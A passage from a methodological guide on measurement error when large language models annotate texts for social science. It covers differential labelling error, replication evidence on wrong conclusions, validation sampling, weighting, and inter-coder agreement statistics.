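The researcher would report that Party B is 8 points more hostile, even though the parties are equally hostile. The model's overall accuracy is still 90% and its F1 is still 0.78, because the totals are the same as in the original example.

A significance test would not reveal the labelling errors, because it accounts for chance in which posts the researcher happened to collect but not for mistakes in the labels. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6.3 to 9.7 points, and labelling more posts would only narrow it around the wrong value.

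### A real gap that shrinks

If the model has the same recall and false-positive rate for both parties, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives a simpler formula:

observed gap = true gap × (recall − false-positive rate)

If a model labels hostile posts with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate for both parties, the observed gap between the parties is 0.8 times the true gap. For example, if 15% of Party A's posts and 25% of Party B's are hostile, the observed rates are 22% and 30%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.

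The observed rates, overall accuracy and F1 are all the same as in the example with no real gap. A researcher with only these figures could not tell whether the parties differ by 10 points or not at all. Calculating the error rates separately for each party would show which is true.

Unequal error rates can also reverse a finding. If 22% of Party A's posts and 18% of Party B's were hostile, a model with the unequal false-positive rates in the table would label 23.7% of Party A's posts and 28.5% of Party B's as hostile, making Party B look more hostile than Party A.

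The same problem affects regressions in general. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) show in *Large Language Models* that when labelling errors are related to the other variables in a regression, the estimate may not approach the true value however much data the researcher adds. For example, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports tests in which cues of prestige shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points, which could distort a comparison between famous and obscure companies.

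### An experiment with 2,361 hypotheses

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, a large replication study, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often real models' errors change a conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks that already had reference labels from published social science research. They divided each collection of texts into two groups in many ways, using either recorded facts, such as an author's sex, or whether a text contained a keyword. Each division gave them a hypothesis to test, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos.

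They tested each of the 2,361 hypotheses with the reference labels and again with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task. This required 13 million labels and 1.4 million regressions. They treated the result from the reference labels as correct and counted four kinds of error:

- **False positive:** the model's labels show a statistically significant difference where the reference labels do not.
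- **Miss:** the reference labels show a significant difference where the model's labels do not.
- **Wrong sign:** both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- **Wrong size:** both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

The table compares GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, with one of the smallest and with labels assigned at random.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
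|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, where there was no significant difference | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Misses, where there was one | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Wrong signs, where there was one | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The study's headline figures for overall risk are about 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest. Overall risk is the average of the false-positive rate and the combined rate of misses and wrong signs, so hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. It is therefore not simply the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong.

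The false positives are the most worrying result. Random labels rarely produced them, because random errors affect both groups alike. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced false positives more than three times as often. Errors that affected both groups equally would mostly have shrunk small differences, so many of these false positives probably came from errors that affected the groups differently (differential error).

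Errors in the estimated size of a difference were common, though the overall risk does not include them. When GPT-4o's labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the size found with the reference labels.

More accurate labels generally carried a lower risk, but high accuracy was no guarantee. On one task that involved coding essays, Baumann and colleagues found a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 and a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. (They averaged F1 across the labels, weighted by how common each was, so a high score can hide poor performance on a rare label.)

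### Results near the threshold

Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a small change in the labels can reverse a conclusion if the p-value is close to 0.05. Suppose that 19% of Party A's posts and 21% of Party B's are hostile. With perfect labels for 5,000 posts from each party, the p-value would be about 0.01. With recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both parties, the observed gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.6, and the p-value would rise to about 0.07. The researcher would then miss a real difference, although a gap of 10 points would still be clearly significant with the same error rates.

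Baumann and colleagues found that where the reference labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the rate of false positives approached 70%. Errors became less common further from the threshold but did not disappear, so a very small p-value from a model's labels does not prove that a difference is real.

Counting conclusions this way can make a trivial change look serious. A move in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a miss, even though the estimate has hardly changed. Some of the 31% must be changes like this, but the large errors in the size of the estimates suggest that many were not trivial.

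### Why prompt wording seemed to matter so little

Baumann and colleagues also tested which features of a task, model or prompt predicted a wrong conclusion. The strongest predictor was whether there was a significant difference to begin with, followed by the task. The analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and the two prompt features together accounted for about 0.1% of that explained portion.

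The analysis does not show that wording is harmless. It examined two prompt features, whether the prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief, so it did not isolate the effect of rephrasing the same instructions. It also included label accuracy as a separate predictor, so if a better prompt helped by making the labels more accurate, most of that benefit would appear as an effect of accuracy.

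A change of wording can also correct one result and spoil another, leaving the average risk the same. Similarly, in the experiment by He and colleagues, reordering the codebook changed many labels but barely affected accuracy.

The choice of model and prompt could change individual results. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination produced a false positive. For 68.3% of those with a difference, at least one combination reversed it. Even with only the seven strongest models, Baumann and colleagues could find a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no difference. These are worst cases, which a dishonest researcher could reach by choosing the combination that gave the desired result. An honest researcher who picked one combination in advance would face the lower risks in the table.

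### How well does the 31% figure hold up?

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so they could treat the remaining labels as correct. Researchers cannot do this with a real collection, because most of its texts have no human labels. The removed texts are probably the ones on which models and people differ most.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people and 13 models label texts from 14 political science studies. In the studies where people agreed more, the models matched a given person's label on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed with each other, and on 66% when they did not. If disputed texts were left in, model and human labels would therefore probably lead to different conclusions more often than they did in the experiment. But for some of those texts, nobody could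 say which label was wrong.

Baumann and colleagues found, surprisingly, no significant relationship between how well human annotators agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Removing the disputed texts may also explain this result. After the removal, agreement was perfect on most of the tasks where they could measure it, which left little variation for detecting a relationship.

The result from the human labels is also an estimate. A non-significant result does not prove that two groups are the same, and another team of coders might have reached a different conclusion on a borderline hypothesis. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) criticise an earlier study for comparing several models with a single pool of human workers, and argue that a fair comparison would also use several pools of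 people. The same objection applies here, because each task had one set of reference labels and 18 models. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results, but some of the 31% might also appear if one careful team of coders replaced another.

The hypotheses may also differ from those in a typical study. Just over half came from splitting texts by a keyword, and researchers might not otherwise have tested many of these differences. A study designed to detect a large difference would face a lower risk. The 31% is therefore best read as a sign that the problem is common, not as the chance that a particular published finding is wrong.

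### Would newer models do better?

The models in the experiment are now old; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. The experiment also limited every reply to 20 tokens, which left no room for a model to reason in writing before choosing a label. No one seems to have rerun the 37 tasks with models from 2026 yet. The risk would probably be lower with newer models, since more accurate models generally did better in the original experiment.

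Nakamura and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the tasks where people agreed more, chance-corrected agreement among the three people averaged 0.61. Excluding one older, weaker model, agreement between the models and the people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. By this measure, the better models label about as well as another untrained coder with the same instructions. But agreement does not measure whether the remaining differences are mainly in one group. Two coders could agree with a third equally often even if only one coder's mistakes were mostly on Party B's posts.

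Other recent research suggests that the choice of model still affects findings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models rate how exposed the same work tasks are to AI. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. When they used the ratings in an economic analysis, one estimate for counties ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant, depending on which model's ratings they used. The study is evidence that the finding depends on the model, but it doesn't show which version is wrong, because no reference labels can settle which exposure rating is right.

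Labelling errors sometimes change the estimated size of an effect but not its direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) re-analyses a trial of lessons meant to improve students' argumentative writing, using essay grades from eight models instead of people. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 with one model's grades to 0.35 with another's. All eight sets of grades suggest that the lessons helped, but the largest estimate is nearly twice the smallest, which would matter to a school deciding whether the lessons are worth the cost. A model's correlation with the human grades did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in its estimate.

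Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used three datasets to show that the choice of measurement can even reverse the sign of an estimate. Yang (2025) reported that when political science studies were re-analysed using model labels, the new estimates varied widely and often altered the original conclusions. But some of the original labels came from older software rather than people, so a changed conclusion could sometimes be an improvement.

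Better models also make it practical to label far more texts, which makes small errors easier to mistake for findings. Suppose a model finds 98% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 1% of Party A's civil posts and 3% of Party B's. It is 98% accurate overall. If 20% of each party's posts are hostile, the model labels 20.4% of Party A's posts and 22.0% of Party B's as hostile. With 5,000 posts from each party, this false gap of 1.6 points is at the threshold of statistical significance. With 50,000 from each, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

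### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

A standard error is a measure of how much an estimate would vary if a researcher repeated the study, and it determines the width of the confidence interval. The usual formula allows for variation in which texts the researcher collects. Messing adds variation in the choice of prompt and model. Leaving out some terms for how these combine, the variance (the square of the standard error) is roughly:

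variance = text variance / number of texts + prompt variance / number of prompts + model variance / number of models

A study with one prompt and one model divides the last two terms by 1, however many texts it has. Messing found that in applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the confidence intervals should have been about two to three times as wide.

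In another test, three models used five prompts each to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but with 2,000 pairs of replies, intervals based on a single model and prompt contained it only 78% of the time. Intervals from smaller samples contained it more often because they were wider.

Messing's "true value" here was the average over all 15 combinations of model and prompt. The test therefore measured how well one combination represented the others, and it would have missed an error shared by all 15. If every available model wrongly flagged Party B's blunt posts, Messing's wider interval could still be centred on a false gap.

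The safety ratings also help explain the result about prompts. The choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wording affecting models differently. Wording can therefore have almost no effect on average but still matter for the model a researcher uses.

### When misclassification matters little

In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) argue that misclassification is "rarely going to overturn conclusions" and usually just makes relationships look moderately weaker. They studied yes-or-no labels as the explanatory variable in a regression, whereas Baumann and colleagues used labels as the outcome.

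For example, suppose that the politicians' hostile posts get 10 more shares than their civil ones on average, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to how often people share a post. Of the 2,600 posts the model flags, 69.2% are truly hostile, compared with 2.7% of those it does not flag. The observed difference in shares is therefore 10 × (0.692 − 0.027), or about 6.7. The researcher would underestimate the effect of hostility but get its direction right.

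The loss is larger when the label is rare. If only 2% of posts were hostile and the model's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, 15.5% of the flagged posts would be hostile. The difference of 10 shares would shrink to about 1.5, which a small study could easily miss.

Bisbee and Spirling tested their argument with simulations and with data in which 14 versions of OpenAI's models inferred politicians' parties from their tweets in 11 countries. The error rates varied little between models, and a statistical correction worked well. But in this test they designed the outcome to be unrelated to the labelling errors, so the result supports their argument only for studies where the two are unrelated. They note that errors about a politician's party can be related to other outcomes, such as the share of a senator's tweets that are about Covid-19.

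In Bisbee and Spirling's second dataset, three GPT models labelled social media posts as offensive or not. The models missed more than a third of the offensive posts but wrongly flagged only about 15% of the others. Bisbee and Spirling acknowledge that their correction might fail or exaggerate the effect under these conditions.

Bisbee and Spirling's view can be partly reconciled with the 31% figure. Most of GPT-4o's errors on real differences were misses, which are expected when relationships look weaker than they are. Wrong signs were much rarer. The false positives are harder to reconcile with their view, because errors unrelated to the groups would seldom create a difference where none exists. They are probably right about studies of large effects in which the researcher mainly wants to know the direction and the model's errors are largely unrelated to the other variables.

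Researchers cannot assume that their study meets the last of these conditions. Bisbee and Spirling recommend using a sample of trusted labels to check how common the label is, how often the model is wrong, and whether its errors are related to the true label, the outcome or the control variables. They suggest that a leading model could supply the trusted labels instead of people, though it may make some of the same errors as the first model.

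## How should a validation sample be drawn, and what can it show?

To find out whether a model's errors are related to the groups in a study, a researcher needs human labels for some of the texts. If the researcher hand-picks those texts, or lets the coders see the model's answers, the check can make a poor model look good. A check with too few texts can miss an error large enough to create a false finding.

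### Settling the definition first

Researchers should define the construct and write the codebook before anyone labels the sample. Otherwise the definition can drift to match the model's output. For example, someone who notices that the model flags sarcastic posts as hostile may decide that sarcasm counts as hostile. That change may be sensible, but researchers have to make it before the final test, and people then have to relabel any posts they coded under the old rules.

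Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, recommend giving the human coders and the model the same codebook, because otherwise a disagreement may only reflect different instructions. Fang and colleagues add that researchers should decide in advance how much agreement with human labels their study needs. A threshold set in advance gives them a reason to stop revising the prompt and makes it harder to settle for whatever score they get.

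### Why skimming the output is not enough

Suppose again that a model labels 5,000 posts from each of two equally hostile parties, and wrongly flags 5% of Party A's civil posts and 15% of Party B's. A researcher who skims 50 rows will see about five wrong labels, one or two on Party A's posts and three or four on Party B's. Even someone who noticed all five would have little reason to suspect a pattern. Most people would notice fewer, because "hostile" looks like a reasonable label for a blunt but civil post until the reader applies the codebook.

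Looking for odd labels has a similar weakness, because it finds only the errors that look odd. It can help a researcher discover kinds of mistakes and improve the codebook, but it cannot give an error rate.

Researchers also cannot rely on a model's reported confidence to identify its wrong labels. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a label and a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev reported at least 90% confidence for 78% of the items, and 62% of those labels were wrong. Rechecking only the low-confidence items would therefore have missed wrong labels on almost half of all the items.

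Checking more texts does not remove the bias from a skewed selection method. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates an evaluation of AI responses in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to be sampled. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

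### Drawing texts with known probabilities

The remedy is a probability sample, in which every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In the simplest version, software picks 200 of the 10,000 posts at random, so each has a 2% chance. If the study compares groups, drawing a set number from each is better, here 100 posts per party. This matters most when the groups differ in size. If Party B had written a tenth of the posts, a simple random sample of 200 would contain about 20 from Party B.

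Documents can have unequal chances of selection as long as the researcher knows those chances and weights the results to account for them. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) checks a model's judgments about whether documents contain names, race and other identifying details, before and after software has removed them. To keep the reading manageable, the researchers gave each short document a 3.84% chance of selection and each long one a 0.715% chance. Each short document in the sample is therefore weighted to represent about 26 documents, and each long one about 140. Without these weights, the error rates would mostly describe short documents.

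The weights should also match what the study estimates. A researcher might want the share of all views that went to hostile posts rather than the share of posts that were hostile. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if a model makes more mistakes on widely seen content, error rates from a convenience sample will be wrong for this purpose. It recommends drawing the validation texts with the same probability design as the main estimate and weighting them the same way.

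### Labelling without the model's answers

The coders should not see the model's labels, explanations or confidence scores. Schroeder and colleagues found that people who see a model's labels tend to repeat them, which inflates the model's score. The researcher should also shuffle the posts, since coders can guess the model's answer if all the flagged posts come first.

*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), an economics paper, gives a good example of this step. Three research assistants with economics degrees labelled 250 articles as "dovish", "hawkish" or "not relevant", using the same prompt and definitions as the models. They did not see the models' labels or one another's, and did not discuss the articles.

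The paper then analysed only the 224 articles that had complete ratings from all three people and all three models. This keeps the comparison consistent but, like deleting refused posts, it could make the models look better than they are if the missing ratings were for the hardest articles.

### Keeping tuning and test texts apart

Researchers usually improve a prompt by looking at its mistakes on some labelled texts. If they then report its score on the same texts, the score tends to be too high, because they have fitted the prompt to those texts. The study-goal example has this problem, because the final agreement of 0.894 came from the same ten conversations that guided the revisions.

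Simply choosing the best of several prompts has the same effect, which Fang and colleagues call the winner's curse. If ten prompts are all 80% accurate and each is tested on 100 texts, some will score above 80% and others below by chance. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 86% on average.

Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled texts into three parts:

- 10–20% to explore, where researchers can inspect errors and rewrite the prompt freely
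- 40–60% to select, where they compare a fixed list of prompts and choose one
- 20–30% to evaluate, where they test the chosen prompt once and report the result

This advice is sound but requires many labels. With 200 labelled posts, only 40 to 60 would be left for the final test. Keeping 200 for that test would mean labelling about 700 to 1,000 in total. Someone who tries only one or two prompts can probably do without the middle part.

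Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, revised the prompt for each task on 250 texts and tested it on 1,000 others. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which uses a model to extract details from research papers, refines its prompts on 26 papers and tests them on a separate 125. A small tuning set may be enough to expose an unclear instruction, but the final test needs more texts because it has to measure error rates.

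### What 200 posts can show

Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen posts from each party, all of them kept for the final test. About 80 of each party's posts will be civil, and the model will have wrongly flagged about 4 of Party A's and 12 of Party B's. The usual 95% interval for the difference between two error rates, p_A and p_B, is:

(p_B − p_A) ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

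Here n_A and n_B count only civil posts, because only a civil post can be a false positive. The table gives the result for three sample sizes if the counts equal their expected values.

| Posts labelled | Civil posts per party | Wrongly flagged, A and B | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1 and 3 | −8 to 28 points |
| 200 | 80 | 4 and 12 | 1 to 19 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 20 and 60 | 6 to 14 points |

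With 50 posts, the interval includes zero, so the researcher could not tell whether the model treats the parties differently. With 200, the 10-point difference is barely detectable, and Fisher's exact test, a stricter test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.06. Because the counts vary by chance, a sample of 200 would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. People would have to label about 350 posts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

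A non-significant difference between groups in a small sample is weak evidence that the model treats them alike. The researcher should report the whole confidence interval and ask whether an error as large as the value at its far end would change the finding.

For a single error rate p among n texts, the simplest interval is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. It works poorly when there are few errors, and statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval:

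[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 4 errors in 80 posts, the simple interval runs from 0.2% to 9.8% and the Wilson interval from 2.0% to 12.2%. Recall is harder to estimate precisely, because the sample has only about 20 hostile posts from each party. If the model finds 18 of 20, the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 70% to 97%.

A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). If none of 80 civil posts is wrongly flagged, the limit is about 3.75%, which could still mean 150 wrong flags among a party's 4,000 civil posts.

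### How many texts to label

Published advice on sample size varies widely. Kotte suggests that even 50 to 100 texts can reveal a serious problem, while Pangakis and colleagues recommend 250 to 1,250, or significantly more for very rare labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes 5–10% of the collection as typical, and *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites simulations in which about 1% is enough if human coders agree well.

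Percentages are a poor guide, because precision depends mainly on the number of labelled texts and hardly at all on the size of the collection. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a guide for linguists, recommends a standard formula. For an expected accuracy p and a margin of error m, the number of texts is:

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

A correction for a collection of N texts then reduces n₀ slightly, to n₀ / [1 + (n₀ − 1)/N]. A researcher who expects 96% accuracy and wants a margin of error of one percentage point needs to check about 1,430 texts from a collection of 50,000, or 1,460 from one of 150,000. The share of the collection sampled falls from almost 3% to about 1%, but the number of texts to check is nearly the same.

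This formula is for overall accuracy, and a study that compares groups should apply it to the error rates within each group. Mistral flagged 60% of non-hateful tweets as hateful, and Kotte's 50 to 100 texts would easily expose errors that frequent. They would be too few to detect the 10-point difference between the parties.

### Oversampling rare labels

When a label is rare, coders working through a simple random sample spend most of their time on texts that don't have it. The researcher can use the model's labels to find more texts that do, as long as the sample also includes texts the model did not flag.

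In the running example, the model flags 2,600 posts and leaves 7,400 unflagged. Suppose people label 100 posts from each pile.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the collection | 2,600 | 7,400 |
| Posts people label | 100 | 100 |
| Posts that each one stands for | 26 | 74 |
| Hostile, according to people | 69 | 3 |
| Not hostile, according to people | 31 | 97 |

Counting the 200 posts equally would give a false-positive rate of 31/128, or 24%, far above the true 10%. Weighting each post by the number of posts it represents gives (31 × 26) / (31 × 26 + 97 × 74), or 10%. The same weighting lowers the recall estimate from 96% to 89%, close to the true 90%.

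However, the recall estimate depends on only three posts. If people had happened to find five hostile posts in the unflagged sample, estimated recall would have been 83%. Oversampling flagged posts is a good way to measure precision, but measuring recall still requires labeling many unflagged posts.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a design of this kind to find mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 police reports of Texas road crashes. They estimated that 5,467 reports mentioned one, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one such case. Instead, they used a text search to pick out 6,840 likely reports, which Jev then labelled. People labelled a sample of these reports without seeing Jev's answers, and the weighted results showed that Jev had found 99.9% of the pregnancies with almost no false alarms. Rafe and Das also had Jev read 499,306 of the remaining reports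 to estimate how many cases the text search had missed.

### Reporting errors by label and by group

A matching overall rate or a high F1 can hide errors in opposite directions, as happened when Zephyr's errors on hate speech cancelled out. The danger is greater when the errors cancel between the groups a study compares. If a model misses some of Party A's hostile posts and wrongly flags the same number of Party B's civil ones, those errors leave the overall rate unchanged but make Party A look less hostile than it is and Party B more hostile.

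| | Party A | Party B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled hostile | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Observed hostile share | 16% | 24% | 20% |

The overall share is exactly right, accuracy is 96% and F1 is 0.90, yet the labels show a false 8-point gap between the parties. The researcher has to report misses and wrong flags separately for each party to find this error.

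In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found an error of this kind in current models by comparing the models' labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Individual crowd workers flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

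Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so the error changed a finding about how conversations develop. Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. The false rise remained even when Haiku was made to flag only as many comments as the crowd did.

Better overall agreement would not have ruled out this distortion either. Yue and Vance prove that a model could flag the same share of comments as the crowd, reach a chance-corrected agreement of 0.9, and still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Those extremes are worst cases, and higher agreement did help on average. But when all seven models flagged as many comments as the crowd, the two that agreed best with the crowd distorted the trend most.

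Their work suggests a simple test for any comparison. The researcher takes only the texts that people labelled non-toxic, or civil, and repeats the study's analysis on them with the model's labels. Because these texts all have the same human label, any difference must come from the model's wrong flags or from mistakes in the human labels. For the two parties, this means comparing the 5% with the 15%.

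### Does every task need its own check?

In 2023, Pangakis and colleagues argued that researchers should check every task. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from 11 datasets and compared its labels with the original human labels. Unlike many earlier tests, theirs used datasets that were not openly available online, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

GPT-4 typically did well across the 27 tasks, with a median accuracy of 0.85 and a median F1 of 0.71. But in nine of them, it either missed more than half of the texts that deserved the label or was wrong more than half the time when it applied the label. F1 was 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another that used the same set of political speeches, so success on one task did not guarantee success on another with the same kind of text.

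Recall was also higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, which means GPT-4 wrongly applied the label more often than it missed it. A researcher who counted GPT-4's labels on those 20 tasks would have overestimated how common the label was, judged against the human labels.

Pangakis and colleagues predicted that the need to check would outlast GPT-4, because a better model can still receive unclear instructions. So far, the evidence supports them. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models in 2026 on 18 social science tasks. The best model on each task beat GPT-4's 2023 score on all but two, yet performance still varied enormously. Claude Opus 5 scored 92.0 out of 100 for identifying types of figurative language and 26.2 for identifying character tropes, which had 114 possible labels. (The scores are F1 averaged equally across labels.)

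Empathy had three labels, so random guessing would be expected to score 33.3, but all 19 models scored lower. A much smaller model trained on human labels had reached 71.6 by 2023, so the human labels contained a pattern that a model could learn. The newer models' labels probably reflected a different definition of empathy from the coders'.

In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) found similar variation when seven models labelled descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The best models scored an F1 above 0.60 on features that texts usually state outright, such as whether the ritual involved dancing or was a funeral. Scores were below 0.30 on features that required interpretation, such as psychological discomfort.

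A model's excellent record on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another. Jev labelled pregnancies in crash reports almost perfectly but performed near chance on empathy.

### Errors that a validation sample can miss

A validation sample measures a model's disagreement with human labels. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. In their 14 tasks, chance-corrected agreement among three political science PhD students ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where agreement was no better than chance and a model's score would therefore mean very little.

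Errors that the coders share with the model do not appear in the validation sample. Suppose the coders also mistake some of Party B's blunt posts for hostile ones, and so mislabel 8 of the 12 civil posts that the model wrongly flagged. The sample would then show 4 wrong flags among 80 civil posts for Party A and 4 among 72 for Party B, or 5.0% and 5.6%. The model's error rates would look similar for the two parties, and the false gap would remain in the study's results.

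People can also make mistakes that the model does not. Goodall and colleagues estimated that human coders missed about half of the instances of coordinated movement and singing in the ritual descriptions, but reported few that weren't there. If a model correctly finds a dance that the coder missed, it will be scored as a false positive against the coder's labels.

The reference labels also depend on what the coders see. In part of the data that Yue and Vance analysed, replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be labelled toxic as other replies when coders read each comment alone, and 3.36 times as likely when they also saw the comment it answered.

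Random samples often miss rare kinds of text as well. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 posts, all from Party B, quote an insult in order to condemn it, and the model wrongly labels every one "hostile". These errors add one percentage point to Party B's observed share, but a random sample of 200 posts has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. A researcher who thinks of such posts in advance can search for them and check them separately.

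## What does coding by two or more people add, and what if they disagree?

When only one person labels the validation sample, a researcher cannot tell how many of the model's apparent errors are really that person's mistakes. Double-coding, in which two or more people label the same texts independently, shows how much the labels depend on who does the coding. It does not show that the labels are right, because two people can make the same mistake.

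### Training coders and settling disagreements

Double-coding usually starts with calibration, in which the coders label a practice batch, compare answers and revise the codebook wherever they read a rule differently. They then label the real sample separately. The practice texts should not count towards the reported agreement, because the coders have already discussed them.

Agreement can be poor without enough calibration. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks by the kind of evaluation they expressed, such as emotion or moral judgement. Two students coded each talk, but the course left no time for rounds of discussion about their disagreements. The students' agreement was low, though lack of discussion may not be the only reason, since none of them was a native English speaker.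 The language models agreed better with an experienced linguist than with the students.

Calibration can also make a model look worse than it is. If the coders agree in conversation that sarcasm counts as hostile but nobody adds this to the codebook, the model will appear to misclassify sarcastic posts when it is only following the written rules. Every decision the coders reach should go into both the codebook and the prompt.

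After coding, researchers usually need one final label per text. They can choose it by discussion, a third person's decision or majority vote. This step is called adjudication. They should also keep the original labels, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how well the coders agreed on their own.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose two people label 200 posts.

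| | Second coder: hostile | Second coder: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: hostile | 10 | 10 |
| First coder: not hostile | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 posts, or 90%. But each coder calls only 10% of the posts hostile, so they would agree on most posts even if they guessed at those rates. Both would say "hostile" by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "not hostile" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, for an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond this:

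kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because when one coder calls a post hostile, the other agrees only half the time. If each coder had called half of the posts hostile, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

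Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, starting from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In this example, alpha is about 0.45. Unlike the basic form of kappa, alpha can handle more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales.

Both measures are unstable when a label is rare and the sample is small. With 100 posts in the same proportions, kappa would still be 0.44, but changing one coder's label on a single post to match the other's would raise it to 0.52.

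Percent agreement and kappa also don't show the direction of disagreement. Suppose the first coder had called all 20 disputed posts hostile and the second had called none of them that. Agreement would still be 90% and kappa would be 0.46, but the first coder would have found 30 hostile posts and the second only 10. Researchers should therefore publish the table of counts as well as the coefficient.

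### Rechecking only the disputed posts

To save time, a researcher might have one person label the sample, compare those labels with the model's, and ask an expert to settle only the differences. The expert then never sees the mistakes that the person and the model share, so the model tends to look more accurate than it is.

Suppose the model and the coder each mislabel 20 of 200 posts, and eight of those mistakes are on the same posts.

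| | Posts |
|---|---|
| Both right | 168 |
| Only the model wrong | 12 |
| Only the coder wrong | 12 |
| Both wrong | 8 |

The model's true accuracy is 90%. Measured against the coder's labels, it appears to be 88%, because the model and the coder agree on 176 of the 200 posts. The expert then labels the 24 disputed posts, all correctly, and 12 of the model's apparent errors turn out to be correct labels. Its measured accuracy rises to 188 / 200, or 94%. The expert never sees the eight posts that both the model and the coder got wrong, so the model's labels for those posts are counted as correct.

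The overestimate equals the percentage of posts on which the model and the coder made the same mistake, here 4 points. If their mistakes were independent, they would have only about two in common, and the overestimate would be 1 point. The method is therefore least reliable when a person and a model misread posts in the same way, for example by treating blunt posts as hostile.

Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. They have used it to evaluate a new laboratory test against an imperfect older one, running a further test on samples where the two disagree. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the method usually overestimates the new test's performance. A later review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, says that experts typically advise against it.

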